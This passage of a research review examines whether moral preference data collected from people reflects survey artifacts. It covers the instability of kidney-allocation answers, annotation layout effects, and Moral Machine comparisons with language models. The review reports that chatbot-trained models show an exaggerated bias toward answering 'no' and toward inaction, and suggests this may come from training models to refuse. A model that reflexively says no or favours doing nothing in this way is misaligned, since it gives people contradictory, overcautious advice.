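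Some benchmarks pool people in this way. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the distribution of people's answers in 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. Its test of general populations combined all the participants in each dataset into one default group and used only English questions. This suits the aim of predicting the answers in a dataset, but predicting the Moral Machine's combined answers well doesn't show that a model can predict the views of people in any one country.

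Separate targets for each country avoid this, but a developer still has to decide what each target represents. A model "aligned with Japan" might match the views of one website's Japanese visitors, the estimated views of all Japanese adults, or the range of views among those adults. Matching only the website's visitors is hard to defend for a decision about public services.

Matching a group's answers one question at a time may also miss how its views fit together. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They either told a model which group to imitate or used a version of it trained on posts from online forums for that group. The trained versions came closer to the groups' answers on individual questions, but they reproduced less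 closely which answers tend to go together across groups, for example whether groups that stress family also stress respect for authority. Their patterns had a correlation of 0.09 with the human ones, compared with 0.16 for the instructed model and 0.999 between two random halves of the human data.

Williams and colleagues also caution that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and that its questions reflect Western assumptions. The Moral Machine's researchers relied on the same survey to show that their clusters were cultural, so their check is also weaker to the extent that the survey's pattern comes from its questions.

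## Do people have stable moral preferences to measure?

Calling a pattern in survey answers an artifact assumes that people had a preference that the survey distorted, but on some questions they may not have had one. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no opinion on the issues pollsters ask about but answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. He called such answers non-attitudes. He found only a low correlation between the answers the same people gave at different times on several political issues.

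In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued instead that people construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. In his view they do care about things, but they don't carry a complete ranking of options in their heads. In gambling experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected.

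Other researchers think people have stable preferences but answer inconsistently because the questions are vague or confusing. One way to test this is to compare people who know a lot about politics with people who know little. If the questions are at fault, both groups should be equally inconsistent, but if people lack opinions, those who know little should be less consistent. Studies of this kind have given mixed results.

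### Why asking twice is not enough

Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and 23% of them change their answer when asked again. Perhaps everyone has a real preference but expresses it imperfectly, giving the favoured answer 87% of the time. Or perhaps 54% have fixed views and the other 46% flip a mental coin. If a person gives one of the answers with probability *p*, two of their answers differ with probability

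$$2p(1-p)$$

which is 0.23 when *p* is 0.87 and 0.5 for a coin flip. Both populations therefore produce the same 23%, and they come apart only after many repetitions:

| Times asked | Share who never change, if everyone has a preference | Share who never change, if 46% have none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 57% | 60% |
| 10 | 24% | 54% |

A third interview adds nothing in this example, because the chance of three identical answers is 1 − 3*p*(1 − *p*), which also depends only on *p*(1 − *p*). Real surveys had a similar problem. *Measuring Issue Preferences* (2017) attributes the long deadlock between the two camps partly to studies that interviewed people three times, which was too few to test how well either model fits.

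In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) repeated a two-option question within the same survey, usually a choice between imaginary political candidates, with a few similar questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer within minutes. In four experiments, Jenke and King compared older questions from a national election survey with improved versions, and none of the improvements changed the instability significantly. A flaw that pushes both answers in the same direction makes them wrong without making them inconsistent, so even a perfectly stable answer can be an artifact.

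Jenke and King propose that randomness is a basic feature of how people decide, and conclude that neither missing opinions nor poor questions explain most of the instability. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, and asked them to vote for four offices based only on that information. The best strategy is to vote for A every time, but 45% of respondents didn't. Some of them may have been hedging, as voters do when they split a ticket.

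Their evidence for a fixed amount of randomness is weaker. In the supplementary appendix for the same project (Jenke and King 2026), about 20% of respondents changed their answer even when the candidates differed on all six attributes. But such candidates can still be hard to choose between if some differences favour one and some the other. A study would have to include easy choices to test whether people change their answers on those too.

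### The same kidney questions in ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which were repeated every time. Only the presentation of these six changed, with the patients swapping sides at random and their features appearing in a different order. The first study analysed 19 people and the second 52, after excluding those who answered fewer than half of the questions.

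In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were controversial. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's own usual choice:

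| Pair in the second study | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time in the controversial pairs and almost never in the easy ones. In the first study, they did so 10% of the time in the only pair that really divided people. Boerstler and colleagues give an overall range of 10% to 18%.

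The measure makes people look more stable than they are. Someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would score about 59%, because one side nearly always comes up more often. Given the spread in individual scores, two answers by the same person to a controversial pair would differ roughly a fifth of the time, close to Jenke and King's figure. But the easy pairs are evidence against a constant level of randomness. In one of them, the patients differed on all five features, four of which favoured the same patient, and people were 99% stable.

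Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the controversial pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took a median of eight seconds, compared with six for the others. People's choices were also less stable when a Bradley-Terry model of their own answers gave the two patients similar scores. This result is partly circular, since the repeated answers helped set the scores.

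People also differed in how consistently they answered. Some gave nearly the same answers each time, while others answered almost at random. If everyone had the same 86% consistency, chance would spread the scores by a standard deviation of 8 to 11 points, depending on how many sessions a person completed. The actual standard deviation was about 14 points.

Similar rates appear outside kidney allocation. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) studied dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8% to 20% of participants in that study reversed their answer about whether someone should make the sacrifice.

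### When the fitted model changes too

If people's answers shift, the weights a model learns from them may shift too. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from different sessions of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time. Each model was fitted to only about 60 answers, however, and when the researchers simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, the models agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the disagreement therefore came from the shortage of data rather than from the participants.

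Models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, so people seem to agree with themselves only a little more than with strangers. This comparison understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, and more data makes a model less erratic.

A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026), recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. These participants were probably more conscientious than the average annotator. Patients now had eight features, and the six repeated pairs ranged from easy (seven features favoured one patient) to hard (four favoured each). Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder pairs. This time the researchers avoided circularity by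 estimating difficulty from questions other than the repeated ones, and they still found that answers were less stable on harder pairs.

They also found signs of drift. Agreement between models from different sessions fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). If people made only random slips, agreement would be the same whether the sessions were one day or ten days apart.

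Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models:

| Answers | Models | People | How their decisions developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Simple from the start, and increasingly so |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More complex at first, then simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Drew on many features throughout |
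| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Drew on many features and kept changing their importance |

A split at the median puts half the sample in the "unstable" group by construction, so the table doesn't measure how many people are unstable in any absolute sense. It does show that the last group is harder to predict than the first. Neural networks trained on one person's answers with a Bradley-Terry objective had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the last group, and a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together had an error rate 5 points higher. Some error is unavoidable, because if someone answers a question one way 80% of the time, no model can predict their answer correctly more than 80% of the time.

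For the last group, models trained on one session tended to make more errors on later sessions, and the increase over time was significant for three of the four training sessions. Random slips alone would not cause this increase, so some of these people were probably weighing the features differently by the end. People in this group also answered faster than those with unstable answers but stable models, which suggests less deliberation rather than a careful revision of their views.

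### Preferences that form during the decision

Choices alone don't show why someone switched answers. The 20 interviews about kidney allocation by Keswani and colleagues give some idea, because participants explained their reasoning aloud. Two of the three comparisons in the interviews came from Boerstler's study, where many people had changed their answers.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, but then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Two others revised their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for reasons. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information might change their minds. Without that information, such people may make different assumptions from one week to the next.

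How much a feature mattered also depended on which patients were being compared. One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Most participants said weighing the features best described their approach, but none could give precise weights. This is close to Slovic's account, in which people know roughly what they care about and work out the rest when they have to. The interviews may exaggerate how much people work out on the spot, since asking for reasons prompts them to think of new ones.

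### Inconsistent ratings of chatbot replies

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to the data used to train chatbots. They sort annotators' responses into four categories that need different treatment. Their term "measurement artifact" is narrower than "survey artifact" and covers failures such as an annotator misunderstanding the task or not reading the reply.

The first test compared pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. A language model converted each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and prompts with similar embeddings counted as similar. In PRISM, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 35.7% were. The PRISM figure is uncertain, because a robustness check with the same similarity threshold and many more pairs put it at 54.9%.

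The strictest test used PRISM cases in which an annotator had rated the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt more than once. In 44 of these the scores differed by 15 points or more, with an average gap of 35. The researchers read each case and assigned it to a category:

| Category | Cases | Example and scores | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
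| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question, interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | Use for training |

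The greeting example provides little evidence about moral preferences. Of the 25 non-attitudes, 18 concerned greetings, thanks and the like, and the other seven concerned factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed none of those as non-attitudes. This pattern partly reflects their method, because they used the type of content to help classify the cases. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the 57% share of non-attitudes is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are. PRISM participants often rated several replies side by side, so a score may also have depended on the other replies on the screen.

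Ghafouri and colleagues used the harm ratings in PluriHarms to study the effect of wording. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged the two prompts to be equivalent in three of them. Of the 281 pairs of ratings for these three prompt pairs, 70.8% differed by at most 15 points, 12.5% by 16 to 30, and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

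The three pairs behaved differently:

| Equivalent pair | Differed by more than 30 points | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding reactor safety | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

On the app question, individual ratings changed widely between wordings, but the changes cancelled out, so a model trained on the averages would learn nearly the same score from either wording. On the reactor question, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and a model would learn that difference. The two reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though, because one refers to maximising power output, which an annotator might take for an ordinary engineering goal.

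In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other. Annotators rated it at least 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases, but a single researcher had decided which prompt was more harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent annotators are also more lenient. An annotator's inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm rating, and the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points higher. Keeping only that half's ratings flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, inconsistency doesn't average out, and a safety model trained on everyone's ratings would be too permissive.

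But the inconsistency in this analysis is not a change of answer. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the annotator's ratings}}$$

PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and dangerous prompts, so an annotator's ratings within a theme should vary. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt 90 scores zero on this measure, while one who gives 10 to a question about recognising the warning signs and 95 to a request for encouragement to self-harm scores high, although the second has arguably read more carefully. The measure may pick out people who draw distinctions, and who would therefore give lower ratings to the mild prompts.

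The 18.6% figure also doesn't clearly match the detailed results, which simulate panels of five annotators. They list 17 prompts that flip when only consistent annotators remain, or 11% of the dataset's 150 prompts. The published figure must either rest on a smaller set or include the 11 prompts that flip when only inconsistent annotators remain. The study also doesn't compare filtering with dropping half of the annotators at random, which would flip some close verdicts too. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve one.

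### Noise, a change of mind or no preference

When somebody answers A one week and B the next, they may have slipped, changed their mind or had no preference to begin with. A model should respond differently in each case:

| Reading | Eight answers might look like this | What a model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A A B A A A B A | A |
| Change of mind | A A A A B B B B | B, if the person had a good reason to change |
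| No preference | A B B A B A A B | Neither |

If a person's answers vary because of noise, their usual answer is the best guide to their preference, and the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of a fixed utility plus random error is about right.

Averaging a person's answers goes wrong if they have changed their mind. Four answers for A followed by four for B average out to indifference, which the person never felt. Giving more weight to recent answers solves this, but later answers aren't always better. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, and offer two explanations, which would produce the same choices. The participants may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers, or they may have grown tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones.

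If a person has no preference between two options, a model trained on their answers should learn none either, and should leave the decision to some other rule or to a human. A neutral survey would produce this result, because the person would choose at random and the estimated utility gap would be zero. But wording sways people most when they have no preference. The average wording effect in published framing experiments would move such a person from choosing option A 39% of the time to 61%, but would move someone who favours A by a utility gap of 3 only from 93% to 97%. Survey artifacts are therefore largest where preferences are weakest, and strong optimisation can then turn those artifacts into a firm rule.

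Constructed preferences don't fit neatly into any one row, because the considerations that come to mind may vary by chance, become stable with practice, or be prompted by the question itself. Someone torn between two strong claims may also choose A one time and B the next without being indifferent.

Even eight answers to the same question are often too few to tell whether a person has a stable preference or is answering at random. Someone who answers by flipping a coin has a 29% chance of giving the same answer at least six times out of eight, and so looking like a person with a preference who occasionally slips. Most moral datasets, including the Moral Machine's, have only one answer from each person to a given question.

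As with order effects, changes in people's answers that cancel out across a population matter mainly for models of individuals. In kidney allocation, the best-tested moral case, people answered consistently when most considerations favored the same patient. They changed their answers mostly when they had to trade one consideration against another, and those trade-offs are what designers most want a model to learn.

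## What have experiments found in trained models?

To test whether a survey artifact reaches a model, researchers can have people label the same items under different versions of a survey, train one model on each set of labels, and compare the models. Kern and colleagues did this in 2023 with the five layouts of their tweet-labelling task, and called the effect "annotation sensitivity". People labelled the tweets for hate speech and offensive language, so the study did not test moral dilemmas.

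### One model for each layout

The shares of tweets that annotators labelled as hate speech and as offensive each varied by about seven percentage points between layouts. For each layout, the researchers used the labels on 2,250 tweets to train BERT, a small language model that can learn to sort texts into categories, and tested it on the other 750. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

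They then tested the models on labels pooled from all five layouts. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rate on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. It ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The model trained on labels from the layout with everything on one screen did worst on offensive language. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

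The models also disagreed about individual tweets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between two models' predictions ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. The labels from different layouts, each the majority vote of three annotators, agreed less, at 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Much of the disagreement in the labels was probably random error, which training smoothed out.

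If each model had learned labeling patterns specific to its own layout, it should have done best on test labels from that layout, but the models did not. This is evidence against a strong layout effect, though the two performance measures could easily miss a weaker one. Balanced accuracy uses only yes-or-no verdicts, so, like F1 in the tests of PAIR, it misses shifts that leave the majority the same. ROC-AUC depends only on how a model ranks the tweets, so it would not change if a layout made every tweet seem slightly more hateful. A more sensitive test would be to compare each model's average predicted probability with the share of positive labels in its layout.

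The experiment also had only one training set per layout, each labeled by a different group of about 180 people, so some of the differences between models may come from who was in each group. Training two models on labels from separate groups that used the same layout would have shown how large this effect was.

Layout had a clearer effect on the test labels, so the same model can score differently depending on how its test labels were collected. Across the training layouts, models for offensive language scored worse on labels from annotators who had judged all their tweets for hate speech first than on labels from annotators who had started with offensive language. Fatigue may again be the reason.

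### Later tests

A search for later work found no experiment that repeats this comparison with moral dilemmas or with a chatbot's reward model. Existing data are of little use for this because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the most widely used RLHF datasets lack repeated items and varied wordings. Researchers would have to collect new answers with at least two survey instruments.

The closest later experiment used a simple driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the game's scoring rules and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. An algorithm that didn't know the rules then had to infer them from these preferences. Because everyone had learned the same rules, the researchers could compare what the algorithm learned with the actual rules, which nobody can do with moral values.

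People comparing two routes in a driving game can judge them by the points earned so far or by how few mistakes the driver made. For example, a car that stops for coins may have more points than one driving straight to a much larger prize it hasn't reached yet. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people judge by points earned. In one experiment with 124 people, some saw each route's points, some saw how far each route fell short of perfect play, and a control group saw neither. When the algorithm assumed that people used the criterion they were shown, it learned a reward that led to near-perfect play more often than it did from the control group's answers. The extra information on the screen changed the learned reward even though the scoring rules were the same for everyone.

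Milder changes had less predictable effects. Training people to judge by mistakes improved what the algorithm learned. Training them to judge by points made their answers fit the algorithm's assumption better, but the learned rewards performed comparatively poorly. Changing only the question's wording made a significant difference in some settings but not others. A change in people's answers therefore doesn't reliably predict the change in the model.

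Language models now do some of the labelling. In 2023 Kern and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew whether task structure affects language models' labels too. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues gave seven language models the same 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the models judged both kinds of speech together, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state their confidence. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and version.

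Each model usually gave the same labels when the researchers repeated a version, so repeating versions would not have revealed the problem. In the versions without a confidence question, the standard deviation between versions was 5.1 percentage points for hate speech, compared with 2.7 between the five layouts that people had used. The comparison is rough because the two sets of versions weren't identical. Reiter and colleagues did not train models on these labels, and leave open whether the differences would carry over.

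### Models that answer "no" to both questions

Most other experiments give moral dilemmas to finished language models. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Both people and the models showed omission bias, a preference for doing nothing whatever the result, but it was stronger in the models. Most of the models also had a yes-no bias towards answering "no", so their advice depended on how the question was phrased.

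404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help, so its two answers contradict each other. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between such versions, while the gaps for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

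Omission bias could be stronger in the models than in people. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the version trained for use as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, had neither bias, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on about 10 million human answers from 160 psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably arise when companies train models to be chatbots.

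This is the best available evidence about where in training the biases begin, but it comes from one family of models. The pretrained model's lack of bias is hard to interpret without knowing how well it handled the dilemmas, because a model that answered nearly at random would also show no bias. Centaur is more informative because it was trained to answer as people do, and its result shows that learning from human answers does not have to produce a strong yes-no bias. But Centaur's training data came from many different experiments, so its result can't show what happens when most of the answers share one flawed format.

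### Separating the word from the verdict

A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, favours the word "no", or favours whichever answer comes last. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes with 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, many of them from the study by Cheung and colleagues. The trials used ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, most of them at several levels of reasoning, which gave 23 configurations.

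Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Support for the action means answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Let *d* be the share of answers that support the action when "yes" expresses support, minus the share when "no" does. A model with a consistent view has a *d* of zero, while one that always answers "no" has a *d* of −1. Printing the two answers in both orders then separates the effect of position from the effect of the word:

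$$\text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad \text{word} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, *d* was −0.91 when "yes" came first, and the published results imply about −0.49 when "no" came first. This gives a position effect of −0.21, towards the last answer, and a word effect of −0.70, towards "no".

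The word effect still combines two things, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label meant which verdict. Any remaining preference is for affirming what the question proposes, whether that is approving or opposing:

| Model | *d*, "yes" first | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict |
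|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The verdict effects for the two Claude models could be due to chance, so their large yes-no biases come from the word and its position on the page, not from the moral question. GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased in an ordinary yes-or-no test, but it has the strongest preference for the affirmative verdict of any configuration. If the effects add up, an aversion to the word "yes" must be offsetting this preference. An auditor who only reversed the question would rank Sonnet 4.5 worst and Luna among the best.

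Every configuration had at least one measurable bias, and newer models were not consistently less biased. The largest word and position effects shrank where models actually did more reasoning, but some biases remained. Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as the reasoning setting rose, while its *d* barely changed.

The models' underlying moral judgments were still fairly stable. Huang had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, varying the scale, its direction and the wording. The ratings stayed much more consistent than the yes-or-no answers. As with people, the biases were largest in dilemmas where a model rated the two options almost equally. When the models could explain their decision in their own words and a second model classified it, the results agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

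These results cast doubt on how to interpret the yes-no bias that Cheung and colleagues found, but not on its existence. The four models they tested may have favored a word, a position or a verdict, and different models may have had different biases. Huang's estimates are limited too, because they rest on at most 18 dilemmas per comparison, however many times each model answered, and some of the dilemmas are famous enough to have appeared in the training text.

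The same problem affects tests of omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend is ready to end its suffering. One question asks whether to have the friend do it, and the other asks whether to stop the friend, who will otherwise go ahead. The paper counts "no" to both as omission bias. By that measure, the rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. But "no" means doing nothing in both questions, so a model that merely favours the word "no" would also be counted as showing omission bias. Adding a pair of questions in which "yes" means doing nothing would distinguish omission bias from a preference for the word "no".

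The rate of answering "no" to both questions also depends on the choice of scenarios. Lee and colleagues kept those on which a model imitating five schools of moral philosophy gave conflicting answers. The eight models answered "no" twice in about 30% of these, compared with 17% of scenarios drawn at random from the full set. A low rate doesn't prove that a model is consistent, because it may also answer "yes" to both questions, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did in 23% of pairs.

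### Where could a model's bias come from?

None of these experiments shows that a model learned its bias from human survey answers. A bias can also come from pretraining text, from other parts of chatbot training, or from the format of the prompt.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) explains that models therefore tend to repeat the most common patterns in that text. If most written discussions of a dilemma advise against intervening, a model could learn to do the same without seeing any survey answers. The pretrained Llama showed neither of the two biases that Cheung and colleagues studied, which is evidence against this explanation for those two biases, but not against it for other biases.

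The effects of chatbot training are harder to separate, because it can include people's ratings of replies, example answers and rules against harmful advice. Annotators may have preferred cautious replies, or a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may treat "no" as the safer answer in general. Only the first explanation involves preference data, and even then the annotators may have valued caution. The bias would be a survey artifact only if something about the rating task led annotators to rate cautious replies higher than they really judged them. Lee and colleagues didn't test any stage of training, but they found that Llama-3.1-70B answered "no" twice in 11% of pairs, while its smaller version did so in 49%. Both are chatbot versions, so this kind of training doesn't have one fixed effect.

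The prompt itself can bias a model's answers. Huang cites a dozen studies from 2023 to 2026 in which models' answers changed with wording, option order, labels or survey form, and notes that the findings resemble those of research on human questionnaires. This resemblance doesn't show that models inherited their biases from people, because the same bias can have different causes. Fatigue, for example, may explain a bias in people but is unlikely to explain it in a model.

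The direction of a model's bias is better evidence of its origin than the size. In the tweet experiments, judging both kinds of speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for language models that gave the offensive-language label first. If those models had simply absorbed people's reaction to this layout, their share should have fallen too. The models' yes-no biases were at least twice as large as people's, but strong optimisation can turn a small lean in the training data into a large one, so the models may still have inherited them.

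### The Moral Machine as a yardstick

A survey artifact can affect the evaluation of a model that never trained on the survey. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave Moral Machine-style dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and compared their AMCEs with those of human respondents. Like people, the models broadly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, although PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in other ways. The models' preferences also tended to be more extreme.

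Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, concluded that the way earlier tests presented the options had distorted their results. Changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's answers, so in their view earlier conclusions about models' moral judgments don't hold up. Correcting the questions put to models, which they criticize, would still leave any artifacts in the human answers used as the target.

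The test has since grown. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* covered 52 models and found that updates did not always bring a model closer to people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which Takemoto published in January 2026, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The distance *D* between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones fell as the number of parameters *S* rose:

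$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human answers. Size accounted for half of the variation. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, especially the smaller ones. Takemoto describes the trend as an improvement in moral judgment.

That description assumes that every human AMCE is worth copying. Suppose that a model matches people on six of the nine attributes and differs only in how it treats age, gender and social status:

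| How the model treats the three attributes | AMCEs for age, gender and status | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the human percentages | 0.49, 0.12, 0.35 | 0 |
| Ignores gender | 0.49, 0, 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Ignores gender and status | 0.49, 0, 0 | 0.37 |
| Ignores all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0.61 |
| Always spares the group that most people spared | 1, 1, 1 | 1.21 |

A model that treats men and women equally scores worse than one that copies the preference for women, although nearly all of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment when they could. It gets the same score as a model with an AMCE of 0.24, which favours women twice as strongly as people did. Ignoring status worsens the score even more, although equality was also the most common setting on the Moral Machine's own status slider. A model that ignored all three attributes, in line with the German ethics commission's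 rule against weighing personal features, would score worse still.

The bottom row may help explain why Takemoto's first four models seemed so uncompromising. The human AMCE for age is 0.49 because people disagree with each other or waver. A model that always gives the majority's answer has an AMCE of 1. On age alone, it would be 0.51 away from the human value, while a model that chose at random would be 0.49 away. The distance measures how well a model reproduces the split in people's answers, which is a strange standard for a system that has to make one decision.

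These penalties can be large compared with the effect of model size. Suppose two models are each at a distance of 0.50 from people on the other seven attributes. If one matches human preferences on gender and status and the other ignores both, the first stays at 0.50 and the second rises to 0.62. Under the scaling formula, making a model about nine times smaller would be expected to increase its distance by the same amount.

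Larger models might be closer to the human figures because they understand the dilemmas better, share more of people's considered values, or reproduce more of the forced-choice preferences. They may also have learned more from published accounts of the Moral Machine, whose results have been public since 2018. A single distance can't distinguish between these explanations. Takemoto also calculated all nine AMCEs for each model, so one could check whether larger models move towards the human figures for gender and status as well as for the number of lives.

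## Which fixes does the evidence support?

Survey researchers have known about most of these distortions for decades and have remedies for many of them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology Can Improve Training Data*, argue that AI developers should adopt these remedies because labelling data is much like answering a survey. Both require a person to understand the question, recall relevant information, form a judgment and fit that judgment to the available answers. Someone may misread an icon at the first step, or find at the last that no answer matches their view.

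Much of their paper consists of hypotheses, because few people had tested the remedies on labelled data. Eckman has since listed newer results in a talk, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2025), including order effects among annotators, a bias that arises when annotators check answers an AI has already filled in, and the replication of labels from under-represented groups. There is much less evidence on whether a fix improves a model trained on the answers than on whether it makes the answers a better record of what people think.

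The clearest model result with human labels still comes from Kern and colleagues. Their models did better on several measures when trained on labels from annotators who answered the two questions about each tweet on separate screens. Part of that gain may come from differences between the people in each group of annotators.

### Random order and split wordings

Randomising the order of questions and the sides of the options takes almost no extra work. As Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out, it stops one order from pushing every respondent the same way, although it doesn't remove the order effect. They cite a 2024 study by Beck and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later in the task. Random order conflicts, however, with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item to label according to which one would improve the model most.

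The dataset also has to record what each person saw. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* that analysts can treat the side of the screen as another attribute of a choice, although most ignore it. If the dataset also recorded the previous dilemma, analysts could look for any carryover that the Moral Machine's averages by position could have missed.

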